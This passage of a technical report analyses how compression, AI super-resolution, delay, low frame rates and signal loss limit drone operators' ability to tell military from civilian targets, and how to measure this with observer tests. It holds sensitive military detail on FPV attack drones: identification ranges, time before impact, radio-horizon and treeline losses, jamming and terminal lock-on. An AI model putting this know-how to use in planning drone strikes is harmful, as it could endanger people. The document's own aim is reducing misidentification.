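A given compression ratio can do much more harm in one system than in another. In *Evaluation of the tactical utility of compressed imagery* (2002), radar pictures compressed at 50:1 and even 100:1 lost little of their value with two of the three methods, apart from a slight loss in counting and identifying vehicles. The third method, standard JPEG, did worse. In *Comparison of JPEG and fractal-based image compression on target acquisition*, Ewing and Woodruff (1996) hid rectangles in pictures of natural terrain and compressed the pictures at ratios of up to 35:1. Observers missed significantly more rectangles after fractal compression, which rebuilds a picture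 from repeated copies of its own parts, than after JPEG.

The effect of compression also depends on the type of camera. Hadar, Goldberg and Topchik (2008), in *The influence of image compression on target acquisition*, found that JPEG 2000 compression made targets harder to find, but less so in thermal pictures than in animation. The Range Commanders Council compressed video of the same scene from three infrared bands, and the long-wave camera gave the best quality for a given bit rate. This is because the lens spreads each point of light over more than one pixel at long wavelengths, so the picture has less fine detail for the codec to remove.

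Newer codecs compress video into fewer bits, but the saving is smaller than their headline figures suggest. According to *UAV-Based Human Body Detector Selection and Fusion for Geolocated Saliency Map Generation* (2024), a study of finding people from drones, H.265 needs up to 50% fewer bits than H.264 for comparable quality, but the fast settings needed to keep delay short do not give the best compression. In *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025), a study of video for remote drivers, H.265 reduced the number of objects that software detected far more than H.264 did, and bicycles became nearly undetectable at low H.265 quality. Buyers cannot judge what an operator will see from a specification that names the codec but omits its settings and bit rate.

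### Adding compression to the range models

In *Effects of image compression on sensor performance* (2008), O'Shea, Jacobs and colleagues tested whether the range models could represent compression as extra blur. They asked observers to identify targets in images compressed by two common methods, each at two strengths. They found that an extra blur applied to every pixel accounted well for the loss in performance.

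An engineer can then treat the codec as a second lens that blurs the image. If compression adds a bell-shaped blur with a standard deviation of one pixel, the Army's example camera keeps 92% of the contrast it would otherwise have for bars at one cycle per milliradian, 45% at three and 11% at five. An observer needs correspondingly more contrast to see the bars, and the TTP value for a target with 10% contrast falls from 20.6 to about 13.5.

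| | Without compression | With one pixel of added blur |
|---|---|---|
| 50% identification of the twelve tracked vehicles | 2.6 km | 1.7 km |
| 90% identification | 0.94 km | 0.62 km |

Modelling compression as blur is convenient because it adds only one number for each codec and bit rate. *On use of image quality metrics for perceptual blur modeling* (2018) supports the method for H.264, within limits. But real blur weakens strong and faint detail by the same proportion, while quantisation deletes faint detail and keeps the rest. In the triangle test with a moving camera, compression reduced contrast but preserved sharpness, which is the opposite of what blur does. A blur value measured on clear, steady pictures will therefore underestimate the loss for a faint target seen from a turning camera.

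Analysts who use the NIIRS scale can estimate the loss in rating levels. Young, Bakir and colleagues (2010), in *Loss of interpretability due to compression effects*, had measured such losses on the video version of the scale. Blasch, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of compression-induced image interpretability degradation*, derived a formula for still pictures:

change in NIIRS = 3.32 log₁₀(E₁ / E₀) − 1.48 (H₁ − H₀).

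E is the steepness with which brightness changes across an edge, and H is the height of the fringe that sharpening leaves beside it. The subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after compression. If compression halves the steepness and does not change the fringe, the picture loses 3.32 × 0.30, or one level. In the equation from which the formula comes, the picture also loses one level when the distance on the ground between pixels doubles, as it does when the camera moves twice as far away.

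The formula assumes that compression barely changes the signal-to-noise ratio. Blasch and colleagues found that they could measure edges reliably only in the simplest pictures, with strong, straight outlines. For ordinary scenes they trained a small neural network on artificially blurred edges, so this method, too, assumes that compression acts like blur.

### Sharp detail that the camera never recorded

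When H.264 and H.265 lose detail, they usually leave blocks, smears or flat patches that let the operator see something is missing. A neural codec, which uses trained neural networks to encode and decode video, can introduce errors that look plausible. So can AI super-resolution, which enlarges a small picture and fills in detail.

A super-resolution network trains on pairs of pictures, one sharp and one degraded, and learns to turn the degraded picture into the sharp one. If it enlarges a picture four times in each direction, it must produce 16 pixels for each one the camera recorded. Many different sharp pictures shrink to the same small one, so the recorded pixels do not determine the answer. A network trained to keep its average error low produces a blurred mix of the possible pictures. A generative network, trained to make realistic pictures, produces one sharp possibility, which tends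 to resemble whatever was common in its training pictures. If those contained many soldiers and few labourers, the network may turn a dark streak in a man's hands into a rifle.

The three-outline example of the military and civilian trucks shows the harm in numbers. Of every 100 trucks of each kind, 60 appeared as shapeless blobs, while 30 military trucks but only 10 civilian ones looked boxy. Suppose the operator confirms only boxy trucks, and a generative decoder starts drawing every blob as a boxy truck.

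| | Military trucks confirmed, of 100 | Civilian trucks confirmed, of 100 | Share of confirmations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blobs shown as blobs | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| Blobs drawn as boxy trucks | 90 | 70 | 56% |

The image limit is 60% in both cases because the decoder has neither added nor removed evidence. But it has removed the operator's reason to answer "cannot tell", so an operator who follows the same rule as before now approves seven times as many civilian trucks.

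UST Media, a trade publisher, reports that the standards group MPAI is developing a neural codec for drones because most existing codecs were not designed for the textures and viewing angles of drone video. Some neural codecs invent detail, but one that stays close to the recorded pixels may well serve an operator better than H.265 at the same bit rate. A buyer can test whether a codec invents detail by filming a man with a shovel from too far away to tell what he is holding, then counting how often the processed video shows something that looks like a rifle. If it ever does, the operator needs a way to switch the processing off.

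### What the software sees and the operator does not

Recognition software that needed more computing power than an aircraft could carry ran on the ground, where it had to work from the same compressed feed as the operator. *Estimating performance limits for automatic target recognition in compressed video* examined that arrangement using H.264 and fifty infrared sequences of ground targets. Software on board may read the uncompressed frames, depending on whether the designers connected it before or after the compression step, so a buyer has to ask.

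Suppose it does, and 500 military and 500 civilian trucks pass along a road. The software classifies 90% of each kind correctly from the uncompressed frames, so it nominates 450 military trucks and 50 civilian ones. The operator classifies 70% of each kind correctly from the compressed feed.

| | Military | Civilian |
|---|---|---|
| Nominated by the software | 450 | 50 |
| Approved by the operator | 315 | 15 |
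| Rejected by the operator | 135 | 35 |

The operator catches 35 of the software's 50 errors despite having the worse picture. But four out of five of the operator's rejections are mistaken, and an operator who learns this afterwards has good reason to start trusting the software, and would then no longer be checking its work. If the operator could see the uncompressed frames and also reached 90% accuracy, they would approve 405 military trucks and 5 civilian ones.

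Those figures assume that the software and the operator make mistakes independently. This may be partly true, since early comparisons cited by Blasch and colleagues suggest that people and programs respond to different features of a picture. *Machine vision-aware quality metrics for compressed image and video assessment* (2024) points out that designers optimised the common codecs for how pictures look to people, and proposes separate quality measures for software.

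Whether compression affects people or programs more depends on the program and the task. Tsifouti (2016), in *Image usefulness of compressed surveillance footage with different scene contents*, found people more sensitive to H.264 compression than automated systems, including face-recognition programs of a type that predates today's neural networks. People had the most trouble with dark scenes, where the face-recognition programs had the least. O'Byrne, Vibhoothi and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Video Compression on the Performance of Object Detection Systems*, ran the neural detector YOLOv5 on 50 surveillance videos at five levels of H.264 quality and found it generally robust to moderate compression. Other neural detectors lose accuracy on compressed thermal images even when a person would notice no change, but training them on compressed images recovers much of the loss.

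Software also struggles with small and inconspicuous objects. *Inter-Feature-Map Differential Coding of Surveillance Video* (2024) tested sending a neural network's intermediate calculations from the camera to the ground instead of the video. This worked better than H.265 mainly for videos with very small objects or objects that blend into the background. It would help a program on the ground find a camouflaged truck, but the operator would have no picture to check.

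## Finding what delay, low frame rates and signal loss remove

Compression removes detail from each picture. The link can also deliver pictures late, deliver too few, or stop delivering them. None of the range calculations covers this kind of loss, because a picture that arrives two seconds late may still be sharp.

### Where the delay comes from

Latency is the time between an event in front of the camera and its appearance on the operator's screen. Engineers also call it glass-to-glass delay, after the glass of the lens and the display. It builds up in five stages.

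| Stage | Why it takes time |
|---|---|
| Capture | At 30 frames per second, an event can wait up to 33 milliseconds for the next frame. |
| Encoding | The encoder has to collect a frame, or part of one, before it can compress it. |
| Relay | The signal needs time to travel, and data queues wherever the link is busy. |
| Decoding | The receiver holds back some data so that uneven arrivals don't make the video stutter, then rebuilds the picture. |
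| Display | A screen that refreshes 60 times per second can add up to 17 milliseconds. |

Delay on the drone's side grows in proportion to video resolution, according to *UAV Immersive Video Streaming* (2023), a survey of the field. The survey also reports that delay limits in wireless research typically cover only queueing and transmission, which are just part of the total delay.

Delay figures measured in software can also leave out part of the delay. *TeleMultiStream* (2026), which describes a system for controlling robots through a headset, starts timing when the camera hands over a finished frame and stops when the program passes the picture to the headset's display system. This leaves out the delays within the camera and the display. *ReDrone5G* (2026), a field trial of drone video over 5G networks, also reports the delay observed by the application. Measuring the full delay requires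 a light in front of the camera and a light sensor at the screen, as in *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026). *A System for High Precision Glass-to-Glass Delay Measurements in Video Communication* (Bachhuber and Steinbach, 2015) describes a simple set-up that is precise to half a millisecond, so a buyer can check a manufacturer's figure cheaply.

The longest delays occur on aircraft that crews control by satellite from another continent. Thirtyacre's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat* puts them at 0.25 to 1.0 seconds in each direction. The video goes up to a satellite, down to a ground station and through ground networks to the pilot, and commands travel the same route in reverse. A geostationary satellite orbits 35,786 kilometres above the equator, so the trip up and down takes at least 0.24 seconds at the speed of light.

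With a delay of one second each way, a pilot waits two seconds to see the effect of a command. SatNews (2009) reported the same "2-second delay" for American drones. Take-off and landing crews avoided it by working near the front with a direct radio link. According to the US National Guard, a newer satellite link for the MQ-9 Reaper cuts transmission time by a factor of ten. The link also works from pole to pole, which geostationary satellites cannot do, so it presumably uses satellites in much lower orbits.

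Small drones have shorter delays, which come mostly from the electronics. *AirSwarm* (2025) measured 174.5 milliseconds for a DJI Tello hovering 10 metres from its receiver, and attributed most of the delay to H.264 coding and the limited Wi-Fi link. *Massive MIMO for Drone Communications* (2017) reported more than 120 milliseconds for digital video and noted that racing pilots used analogue transmission to reduce the delay. *Embodied Flight with a Drone* (2017) reported 48 milliseconds with an analogue-style FPV camera and goggles.

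Distance alone adds little delay. The Financial Times' *Ukraine's drone pilots hit Russian targets from 500km away* describes a pilot who shot down a Russian drone from about 200 kilometres away. Light covers 500 kilometres of optical fibre in 2.5 milliseconds, so most of the delay in such a system comes from coding, relays and queues.

### Confirming a scene that has changed

The table shows how far a person walking at 1.5 metres per second and a car driving at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) move during these delays.

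| Link | Delay | Person | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV camera and goggles | 0.05 s | 7 cm | 0.7 m |
| Small Wi-Fi drone | 0.17 s | 26 cm | 2.6 m |
| Satellite, one way, shortest | 0.25 s | 38 cm | 3.8 m |
| Satellite, one way, longest | 1 s | 1.5 m | 15 m |
| Satellite, both ways, longest | 2 s | 3 m | 30 m |

The operator's thinking time adds to the delay. Suppose the video takes one second to arrive, the operator takes one second to decide, and the confirmation takes one second to reach the aircraft. By then, the car is 45 metres from where the picture showed it. That is more than a third of the picture's width for the Army's example camera at 3 kilometres.

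Delay makes an operator's information about where a vehicle is and who is near it out of date, but it does not affect whether the image is detailed enough to tell a military vehicle from a civilian one. With a two-second control loop, a pedestrian who appears 4 metres from a parked truck may be only a metre from it when a command takes effect.

Delay can also cause the system to apply an operator's correct judgement to the wrong object. If the operator places a cursor on a truck and the system sends only the cursor's position, the onboard software applies that position to a newer frame, where another vehicle may be in the same spot. Designers can avoid this by sending the frame number with the position, so that the software can find the truck in the old frame and follow it to the current one. The operator can also confirm a numbered box that the onboard software keeps on the vehicle, which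 works as long as the box has not switched to a different vehicle in the meantime.

Freezing the picture helps operators mark fixed targets at low frame rates, but it doesn't solve the problem of targets that move while the operator aims. In one experiment that Hershberger and Farnochi (1981) review in *Application of Operator Video Bandwidth Compression/Reduction Research to RPV System Design*, operators froze the picture, moved a cursor onto the target and then released the picture to check the result. They did this as well at one frame every four seconds as at 7.5 frames per second. The targets in that research were mostly large and fixed, such as bridges and refineries.

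### Steering the camera at low frame rates

A low frame rate saves a lot of data. For the reconnaissance drone in the Hughes research, the Army planned to go as low as 0.12 frames per second, or one picture every 8.5 seconds. Flying at 130 km/h and an altitude of 1,000 metres, with a field of view of 4.8 degrees, the drone would cross the visible ground in 7.8 seconds, so narrow strips between pictures would never appear on the screen.

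Agin and colleagues tested low frame rates by having fifteen Hughes employees steer a simulated drone camera across aerial photographs until they found a rectangle, then bring it to the centre of the screen. The average search took 57 seconds at 7.5 frames per second, 71 at 1.88, 116 at 0.47 and 155 at 0.12. A real drone could have kept the area in view for about 93 seconds. Within that time, the employees found 80% of the rectangles at the highest rate and 10% at the lowest.

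How well observers centred the rectangle depended heavily on the controls. One method used on-screen markers to show where the camera was pointing and where the next picture would be centred, and cancelled out the drone's movement. Observers using it averaged 6.7 seconds and succeeded at every frame rate. With two ordinary kinds of control, they averaged 60 and 79 seconds, and at 0.12 frames per second they succeeded within the time limit in only 8% and 21% of attempts. They often overshot and lost the rectangle. Research at TNO, summarised in *Human factors issues in UAV platform and sensor control*, also found that predictions and graphical overlays can partly make up for low update rates and delay.

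In another experiment in the Hughes review, operators used ordinary controls to aim at a tank. Centring it took 16 seconds at 30 frames per second and 61 seconds at 0.94. The final aiming error grew from 0.8 to about 4.5 milliradians. At 3 kilometres, that is an increase from 2.5 metres to 13.5, which can put the crosshair on the neighbouring vehicle.

Delay harms steering in a similar way. In Thirtyacre's experiment, 29 fighter pilots flew 348 simulated dogfights with varying delays between their controls and the aircraft. The score ran from −1 (directly in front of the opponent) to 1 (directly behind). A delay of 1.25 seconds lowered the score by about 0.4 in fights that began at high speed. Pilots rolled past the angle they wanted, and at delays of 0.75 seconds or more they also struggled to control their speed.

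None of this shows that the observers had trouble identifying anything. Agin and colleagues used a conspicuous rectangle, 1.5 times as long and high as a tank, so that differences in visibility would not affect the steering results.

### Identifying the target at low frame rates

Frame rate matters much less when the camera already points at a stationary target. Hershberger and Farnochi compared three studies of detection and recognition at rates between 0.23 and 30 frames per second. They concluded that even the lowest rate did not make observers worse at either task, although it did make them wait for the first picture. In one study, a simulated aircraft flying at 207 metres per second covered about 1.5 kilometres before that picture appeared, so observers recognised targets from closer range. The differences disappeared when the researchers subtracted the wait.

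Results differed for faint, moving objects. In *Perceptual Study of the Impact of Varying Frame Rate on Motion Imagery*, a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Fenimore, Irvine and colleagues showed nine viewers 288 ten-second clips of an artificial "bug" that was 1%, 2% or 5% darker than its background. Viewers had to detect the bug or pick it out from similar objects. They generally did significantly worse at both tasks below 10 frames per second. Faster movement made the bug easier to detect at 30 frames per second but harder at 1.

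Both findings are plausible. A parked truck looks much the same in every frame, so one good picture contains most of what the operator can learn. A faint figure stands out because it moves, and a few scattered pictures show little of that movement. A person takes two steps in about a second, so video at one frame per second may show the legs in nearly the same position in every frame. That would remove some of the advantage video had over stills in the nine-person experiment.

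*Review of Low Frame Rate Effects on Human Performance* (Chen and Thropp, 2007) surveyed more than 50 studies and found strong support for a threshold of around 15 frames per second for many control and perception tasks. At around 10, performance was often acceptable but weaker. A buyer whose operators must judge people on foot should therefore ask for at least 10 to 15 frames per second when the link is at its worst. One or two may be enough for looking at a parked vehicle if something other than the operator steers the camera.

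Sending more frames per second usually means fewer pixels per frame or stronger compression. Swartz, Wallace and colleagues, in *UAV Imagery Frame Rate and Resolution Requirements Study*, tested operators on real mission footage and found that lowering either the frame rate or the resolution harmed detection, recognition and tracking of military targets. Which of the two had more influence depended on the measure. Fenimore, Yen and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of interpretability of 1080p30 and 720p60 motion imagery*, compared two formats that carry similar numbers of pixels per second, about 62 million and 55 million. Which format image analysts preferred depended on the size of the target and how it moved.

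Frame rate also limits how well an operator can track one vehicle. At one frame per second, a car travelling at 15 metres per second moves 15 metres between frames. In a line of similar cars spaced 15 metres apart, each car appears where the car in front of it was in the previous frame, so the traffic seems to stand still. An observer following a truck from an army depot could switch to another truck without noticing. *Airborne tracking resolution requirements for urban vehicles* describes a test of this in which observers watch footage at different frame rates and resolutions and say where a moving vehicle ended up.

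The frame rate may change during a flight. The capacity of an air-to-ground link can vary dramatically over short periods (Kopansky, Chaudhry and colleagues, *H.264 Format/Bitrate/Quality Tradeoff Study*, 2010). A system that drops frames when capacity falls should show the operator the current frame rate and how old the picture is.

### The last seconds of an FPV flight

An FPV pilot needs a wide view to fly, and a wide view leaves few pixels for the target. Suppose the nose camera records 720 pixels across 120 degrees with a lens that keeps straight lines straight. Such a lens stretches the edges of the picture, so the centre gets only

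360 / tan 60° = 208 pixels per radian.

A vehicle 3 metres across at a distance of R metres then spans 3 × 208 / R pixels, or 312 / R cycles. Johnson's averages give these distances for 50% success, with the time left before impact:

| Task | Cycles | Distance | Time left at 20 m/s | Time left at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1.0 | 312 m | 15.6 s | 11.2 s |
| Recognition | 4.0 | 78 m | 3.9 s | 2.8 s |
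| Identification | 6.4 | 49 m | 2.4 s | 1.8 s |
| Identification, 90% success | 11.2 | 28 m | 1.4 s | 1.0 s |

A speed of 20 metres per second is modest for a loaded attack drone. Racing drones can exceed 100 km/h, according to *Massive MIMO for Drone Communications*. At the Hornet's reported 200 km/h, an operator using the same camera would have 0.9 seconds to identify a target.

Some wide lenses make straight lines look curved and keep more pixels in the centre of the image. If every degree of the view gets the same number of pixels, the identification distance rises from 49 to 81 metres, and the time to cover it at 20 metres per second rises from 2.4 to 4 seconds. Blur, noise and compression shorten both.

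The video delay takes up 0.17 of the 2.4 seconds and deciding takes another second, which leaves the pilot about 1.2 seconds to turn the drone away. The pilot has also been steering throughout. *Determining Human Perceptual Envelope in Fixed Wing UAV Surveillance* describes a similar conflict for fast reconnaissance drones, where flying lower makes targets appear larger but keeps them on the screen for less time.

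Identifying what a person is carrying is much harder. By Adomeit's provisional standard, the FPV camera shows enough detail to tell a weapon from a tool only within 7 metres, about a third of a second before impact. A pilot using this camera to attack someone on foot has to identify the object by other means, such as a reconnaissance drone with a longer lens.

### Why the picture fails near the ground

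The calculation assumes that the picture survives until impact, but radio video often breaks up as the drone descends. High-frequency radio needs a nearly clear line between the drone and the operator's antenna. The curve of the earth cuts that line at a distance of roughly

d = 4.12 × (√a + √h),

where d is in kilometres, and a and h are the heights of the antenna and the drone in metres. The factor 4.12 allows for the slight bending of radio waves in the air. With an antenna 5 metres high, the line reaches 50 kilometres to a drone at 100 metres, but only 22 kilometres at 10 metres and 15 at 2 metres. Post (2025), in *Ukraine is deploying new drones to target Russian armor beyond radio horizon*, reports that Ukrainian manufacturers were scrambling to get past this limit, because Russia kept valuable equipment behind it.

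Trees and buildings usually block the line of sight sooner. Suppose a row of trees 15 metres high stands between the pilot and the target vehicle, close to the vehicle. From several kilometres away, the pilot's line of sight passes over the trees almost horizontally, so the signal weakens sharply once the drone drops below about 15 metres. In a 30-degree dive, the drone is then 30 metres from the vehicle. The pilot can identify the vehicle from 49 metres, and so has about one second of clear enough picture before the signal weakens. In a 10-degree dive, the drone drops below the treetops 86 metres from the vehicle, and the picture fails before the pilot can identify the vehicle.

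How the picture fails depends on the link:

| Link | Delay | What the operator sees as the signal weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Analogue radio | Shortest, because the drone sends the picture almost as the camera reads it | Snow and rolling lines that gradually hide detail |
| Digital radio | Longer, because of encoding and decoding | A clear picture, then blocks, a freeze or a blank screen |
| Fibre-optic cable | Depends on the electronics; 20 km of fibre adds 0.1 milliseconds | A steady picture until the cable breaks |

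Snow on an analog video feed shows the pilot that the picture is getting worse, but a frozen digital picture can look like a quiet scene, especially if the camera was steady and nothing was moving. The system should clearly warn operators that a frame is frozen before it lets them confirm a target from it.

Errors also spread further in modern digital video than in the systems of the 1970s. In one experiment that Hershberger and Farnochi review, jamming that corrupted one bit in a hundred did not affect how well operators recognised vehicles. That system compressed each frame separately, whereas a single error in H.264 video can damage every frame until the encoder sends another complete one, perhaps a second later.

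A drone connected by fibre-optic cable does not lose its video signal to radio jamming or when it drops below the radio horizon. It unwinds the cable as it flies, and the operator can keep a clear picture until impact. The cable adds weight, can snag or break, and limits the drone's range to the cable's length. It is the best of the three links for checking a target in the last few metres, provided the camera is good enough and the pilot still has time to turn away.

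Jamming may affect only one direction of a radio link. Noise that overwhelms the operator's antenna removes the picture. If the noise overwhelms the drone's receiver instead, the picture still arrives but commands are blocked, so an operator can watch the drone approach an ambulance and be unable to stop it. SPARTANAT (2026) reports that standard FPV drones have a range of 5 to 10 kilometres and are vulnerable to Russian jamming. In trials by Ukraine's defence ministry, newer models worked at up to 25 kilometres under several types of jamming.

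### Locking on from farther away

Automatic terminal guidance, like the Hornet's, lets a drone continue without a signal, because it needs no commands after the pilot has marked a target. DroneXL (2026) reports that such guidance was already standard across Ukraine's FPV fleet in October 2025, when modules from The Fourth Law sold for around $70. At the company's lowest level of autonomy, a human picks every target.

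The TFL-1 module guides the drone through the last 400 to 500 metres, Velhan reports in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, citing the French newspaper Le Monde. This solves the steering problem, including the effects of delay and low frame rates. But if the pilot loses control at that distance, they must decide on the target from farther away, when the picture shows far less.

The next table gives the number of pixels across a 3-metre vehicle for four possible cameras. By Johnson's averages, an operator needs 8 pixels to recognise the vehicle and about 13 to identify it.

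| Camera | At 500 m | At 400 m | Distance for 50% identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 720 pixels across 120 degrees | 1.2 | 1.6 | 49 m |
| 1,920 pixels across 120 degrees | 3.3 | 4.2 | 130 m |
| 720 pixels across 60 degrees | 3.7 | 4.7 | 146 m |
| 1,920 pixels across 60 degrees | 10.0 | 12.5 | 390 m |

With the first camera, the vehicle covers only one or two pixels, and the pilot has about a 1% chance of recognising even its class. The software would also have little to follow, so drones that lock on at 400 metres probably carry a better camera. Only the last camera gives the pilot close to a 50% chance of identifying the vehicle at that distance, and its view is half as wide. A second camera with a longer lens would let the pilot fly with a wide view and use a narrow one to confirm the identification.

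Crews ask for better equipment. A source in Ukraine's armed forces told the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor that improved cameras help operators see the target more clearly. Seeing the target clearly is also a difficulty with guided bombs for larger drones. The operator would click on an object on the screen and release the bomb, which the newsletter says would allow drones to attack from higher altitudes. At higher altitudes, each pixel covers more of the target unless the lens is also longer.

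Locking on early also leaves more time for the scene to change before the drone arrives. At 20 metres per second, a drone takes 20 seconds to fly 400 metres. In that time a person can walk 30 metres, enough to come out of a house and reach the truck. Those 20 seconds are ten times the two-second delay of a slow satellite link, and a faster link does not reduce them.

If the link holds, the pilot can identify the vehicle with the first camera about 18 seconds after a lock at 400 metres, and can still call off the attack. But the software is most useful when the link fails, after which nobody can correct a mistake. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes video that Russian forces intercepted from a Ukrainian drone, in which the drone locks on to its target and continues after losing the signal.

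A manufacturer could program the drone to break off its attack if the link fails before the operator confirms the target a second time at close range. That would keep the human check but let jamming easily stop the drone, which the guidance was built to prevent. Requiring a second confirmation is much less of a drawback on a fibre-optic drone, because the link normally lasts until impact.

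## Testing the prediction with human observers

A calculated range depends on assumptions about the target, the weather, the codec and the observer, and only a test with people can show whether those assumptions hold for a particular system. The test should distinguish detail lost in the link from detail that observers miss. Trained observers with unlimited time and no other duties answer the same questions about each scene twice, once using the video as the camera recorded it and once using the video as it arrived on the operator's screen. Because only the video changes, a drop in the score measures the loss due to the link.

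The testers store the uncompressed video on board and record the received video on the ground during the same flight. They also need close-up pictures to check that the observers know the targets. Suppose the observers score 98% on the close-ups, 80% on the uncompressed video and 65% on the received video. Distance and the camera then lower the score by 18 percentage points, and the link lowers it by another 15, so a better link could raise the score by at most 15 points.

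The image limit is at least as high as the score observers achieve on the received video, and skilled observers who have enough time probably score close to the image limit.

Observers who have seen the clear version of a scene may remember the answer when they see the poor version. In *Target Acquisition*, a study of thermal pictures by the Dutch institute TNO, Valeton and Bijl (1995) noticed during training that some observers learned to recognise the pictures instead of the vehicles. They therefore used different pictures for the experiment and no longer told observers whether they were right. In a paired test, half the observers should also see the poor version first, and the two sessions should be a few days apart.

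### The Army's procedure

Vollmerhausen and Jacobs describe a typical field test with six tracked vehicles. The testers film each vehicle from three sides at five distances, which gives 90 pictures. The distances range from one where most observers succeed to one where most fail, because the testers could learn little about the camera from close-range scores alone. Ten to twenty observers take part, and each must first show that they can name every vehicle.

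The observers must have no clue except how the target looks in the picture, so it is best to keep them away from the test site. The footage can also contain other clues. If the testers film all the military trucks in the morning and all the civilian ones in the afternoon, observers can answer correctly by looking at the shadows instead of the trucks.

Training need not take long. Valeton and Bijl trained students and drafted soldiers on six vehicles in four to five hours. After each session, they showed every observer a table of which vehicles that person had mistaken for which. One observer's score rose from 69% to 96%. The final results should include the same kind of table, because frequent confusion between two vehicles may not be apparent from an average score.

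Recorded video seems to be an acceptable substitute for watching live. During the field trial that supplied the Dutch pictures, one observer did the task on site, and others later repeated it from the tapes. Their results did not differ significantly, though a comparison with a single on-site observer is weak evidence.

### Correcting for guesses and mistakes

Some correct answers are lucky guesses. The standard correction is

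corrected score = (measured score − chance) / (1 − chance),

where "chance" is the score from guessing blindly. With twelve equally common vehicles, it is 1/12, or 8.3%.

People also make mistakes that have nothing to do with the picture. In the Army's experiments, groups of observers got about 10% of answers wrong even at close range, and Vollmerhausen and Jacobs could not link these errors to image quality, training or apparent motivation. To correct for both guesses and mistakes, replace the 1 in the formula with 0.9:

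corrected score = (measured score − chance) / (0.9 − chance).

For the Army's example camera, 1.7 kilometres from the twelve tracked vehicles, the TTP metric predicts 68% success without compression and 50% if compression adds one pixel of blur. Testers invert the formula to compare these predictions with observers' scores. For the uncompressed video, observers should score 0.68 × (0.9 − 0.083) + 0.083, or 64%. The measured scores in the table are invented.

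| | Uncompressed video | Received video |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 68% | 50% |
| Score the observers should get | 64% | 49% |
| Score they do get | 62% | 40% |
| Corrected for guesses | 59% | 35% |
| Corrected for guesses and mistakes | 66% | 39% |

The prediction was nearly right for the camera but underestimated the loss from the link. Compression reduced performance by 27 percentage points instead of the predicted 18, so the engineers should not have modelled it as one pixel of blur.

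The correction for guesses assumes that observers either know the answer or guess at random. An observer who has narrowed the choice to two similar tanks will guess right half the time, not one time in twelve, so the corrected score still includes some lucky guesses.

With two equally likely answers, guessing is right 50% of the time on average, and the score corrected for guessing equals the lower bound for D in the image-limit formula.

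Correcting for observers' mistakes helps to estimate what can be identified from the picture. An estimate of how often operators will attack the wrong vehicle should leave out this correction, because operators will make such mistakes too. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs did not know whether the 10% rate also applies in the field, and they do not use the correction for small groups of very experienced observers.

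### How many judgements are enough

If observers are right in 90 of 100 independent judgements, their true success rate could easily be a few points higher or lower. A common formula for the 95% interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the measured score, n the number of judgements and z = 1.96. For a score of 90%, it gives:

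| Independent judgements | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 20 | 70% to 97% |
| 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 400 | 87% to 93% |
| 1,000 | 88% to 92% |

One person's repeated answers about the same picture are not independent, because someone who mistakes a shovel for a rifle once will probably do so again. Valeton and Bijl showed each picture five times to about twenty observers. They calculated that a score's standard deviation would be at most 5 percentage points with 100 separate observers and at most 11 points with 20. For their own 100 answers, the maximum lay between those figures. If those answers carried as much information as 50 independent ones, a score of 90% would have a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 96%.

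Adding observers does not make up for a lack of scenes. If a hundred people judge the same three trucks, the results show only how well people identify those trucks.

Measuring rare errors takes especially large samples. Suppose observers look at 60 independent pictures of civilian trucks and never call one military. If their true error rate were 5%, they would still make no errors in about one of every 22 such tests. A perfect score on 60 pictures therefore cannot rule out an error rate of nearly 5%.

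Judging the same scenes in both the uncompressed and the received video makes a loss of accuracy easier to detect. Suppose 100 observers each judge a different scene in both versions, and 90 are right with the uncompressed video and 80 with the received video. The 95% intervals for the two scores overlap, but comparing each observer's two answers can still reveal a loss. Suppose 12 observers were right only with the uncompressed video and 2 only with the received video. If the link made no difference, each of those 14 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur only 1.3% of the time.

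### Differences between observers

Individual observers can score far above or below the group average that the range models predict. In a 1969 experiment that Sjaardema and colleagues describe, observers tried to read letters and digits too small to see fully, and their scores ran from 50% to 97%.

Valeton and Bijl found about 30% of their observers unsuitable for the task, while a few were exceptionally good. The soldiers, who had experience with thermal imagers, did no better overall than the students, so a buyer can't assume that military experience makes up for a poor picture.

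To estimate the image limit, testers should use the best observers, because a weak observer's errors may come from a lack of skill rather than from the image. To predict how well a unit will perform, they should test its own operators and report each operator's score separately.

The highest score in a group is partly luck. If fifteen equally skilled observers each have an 80% chance of judging a picture correctly, and each judges 100 pictures, the best of them will typically score about 87%. Testers should retest the top scorers with new pictures before treating their results as evidence of what the video allows observers to identify.

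### Scoring "cannot tell"

An operator can decline to confirm a target, so a test that requires an identification every time does not reproduce the operator's task. Valeton and Bijl had observers name the vehicle after each five-second clip, even if they were unsure. The observers also had to say whether they could identify the vehicle, could only tell its class, or could only see that something was there.

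Over a wide range of distances, observers named the vehicle correctly when forced to answer, but did not feel sure enough to report an identification when free to withhold one. In some runs, forced answers more than doubled the distance at which observers reached 70%. Forced answers come closer to measuring the information in the picture, while free answers show what an operator would do with it.

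Observers chose when to report as the vehicles approached. Their first identification was right about 80% of the time, and their first recognition 75%. Individual accuracy on recognition ranged from 55% to 97%, mainly because cautious observers waited longer before reporting; skill had little to do with it. The students were more cautious than the soldiers.

These percentages hardly depended on distance or type of vehicle. Valeton and Bijl suggest that each observer has a fixed idea of acceptable risk and reports as soon as the picture is clear enough to bring the risk down to that level. If so, operators with a better camera may confirm targets from farther away but make just as many mistakes. To reduce mistakes, the unit would also have to change the operators' instructions.

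This invented example shows how much the scoring matters. Observers look at 100 military and 100 civilian trucks.

| Answer | Military trucks | Civilian trucks |
|---|---|---|
| "Military" | 60 | 5 |
| "Civilian" | 10 | 55 |
| "Cannot tell" | 30 | 40 |

The observers call 65 trucks military, and 60 of them (92%) are. If they had to answer every time and tossed a coin when unsure, they would call 100 trucks military, and only 75 of them (75%) would be. That would put 25 civilian trucks in danger instead of 5.

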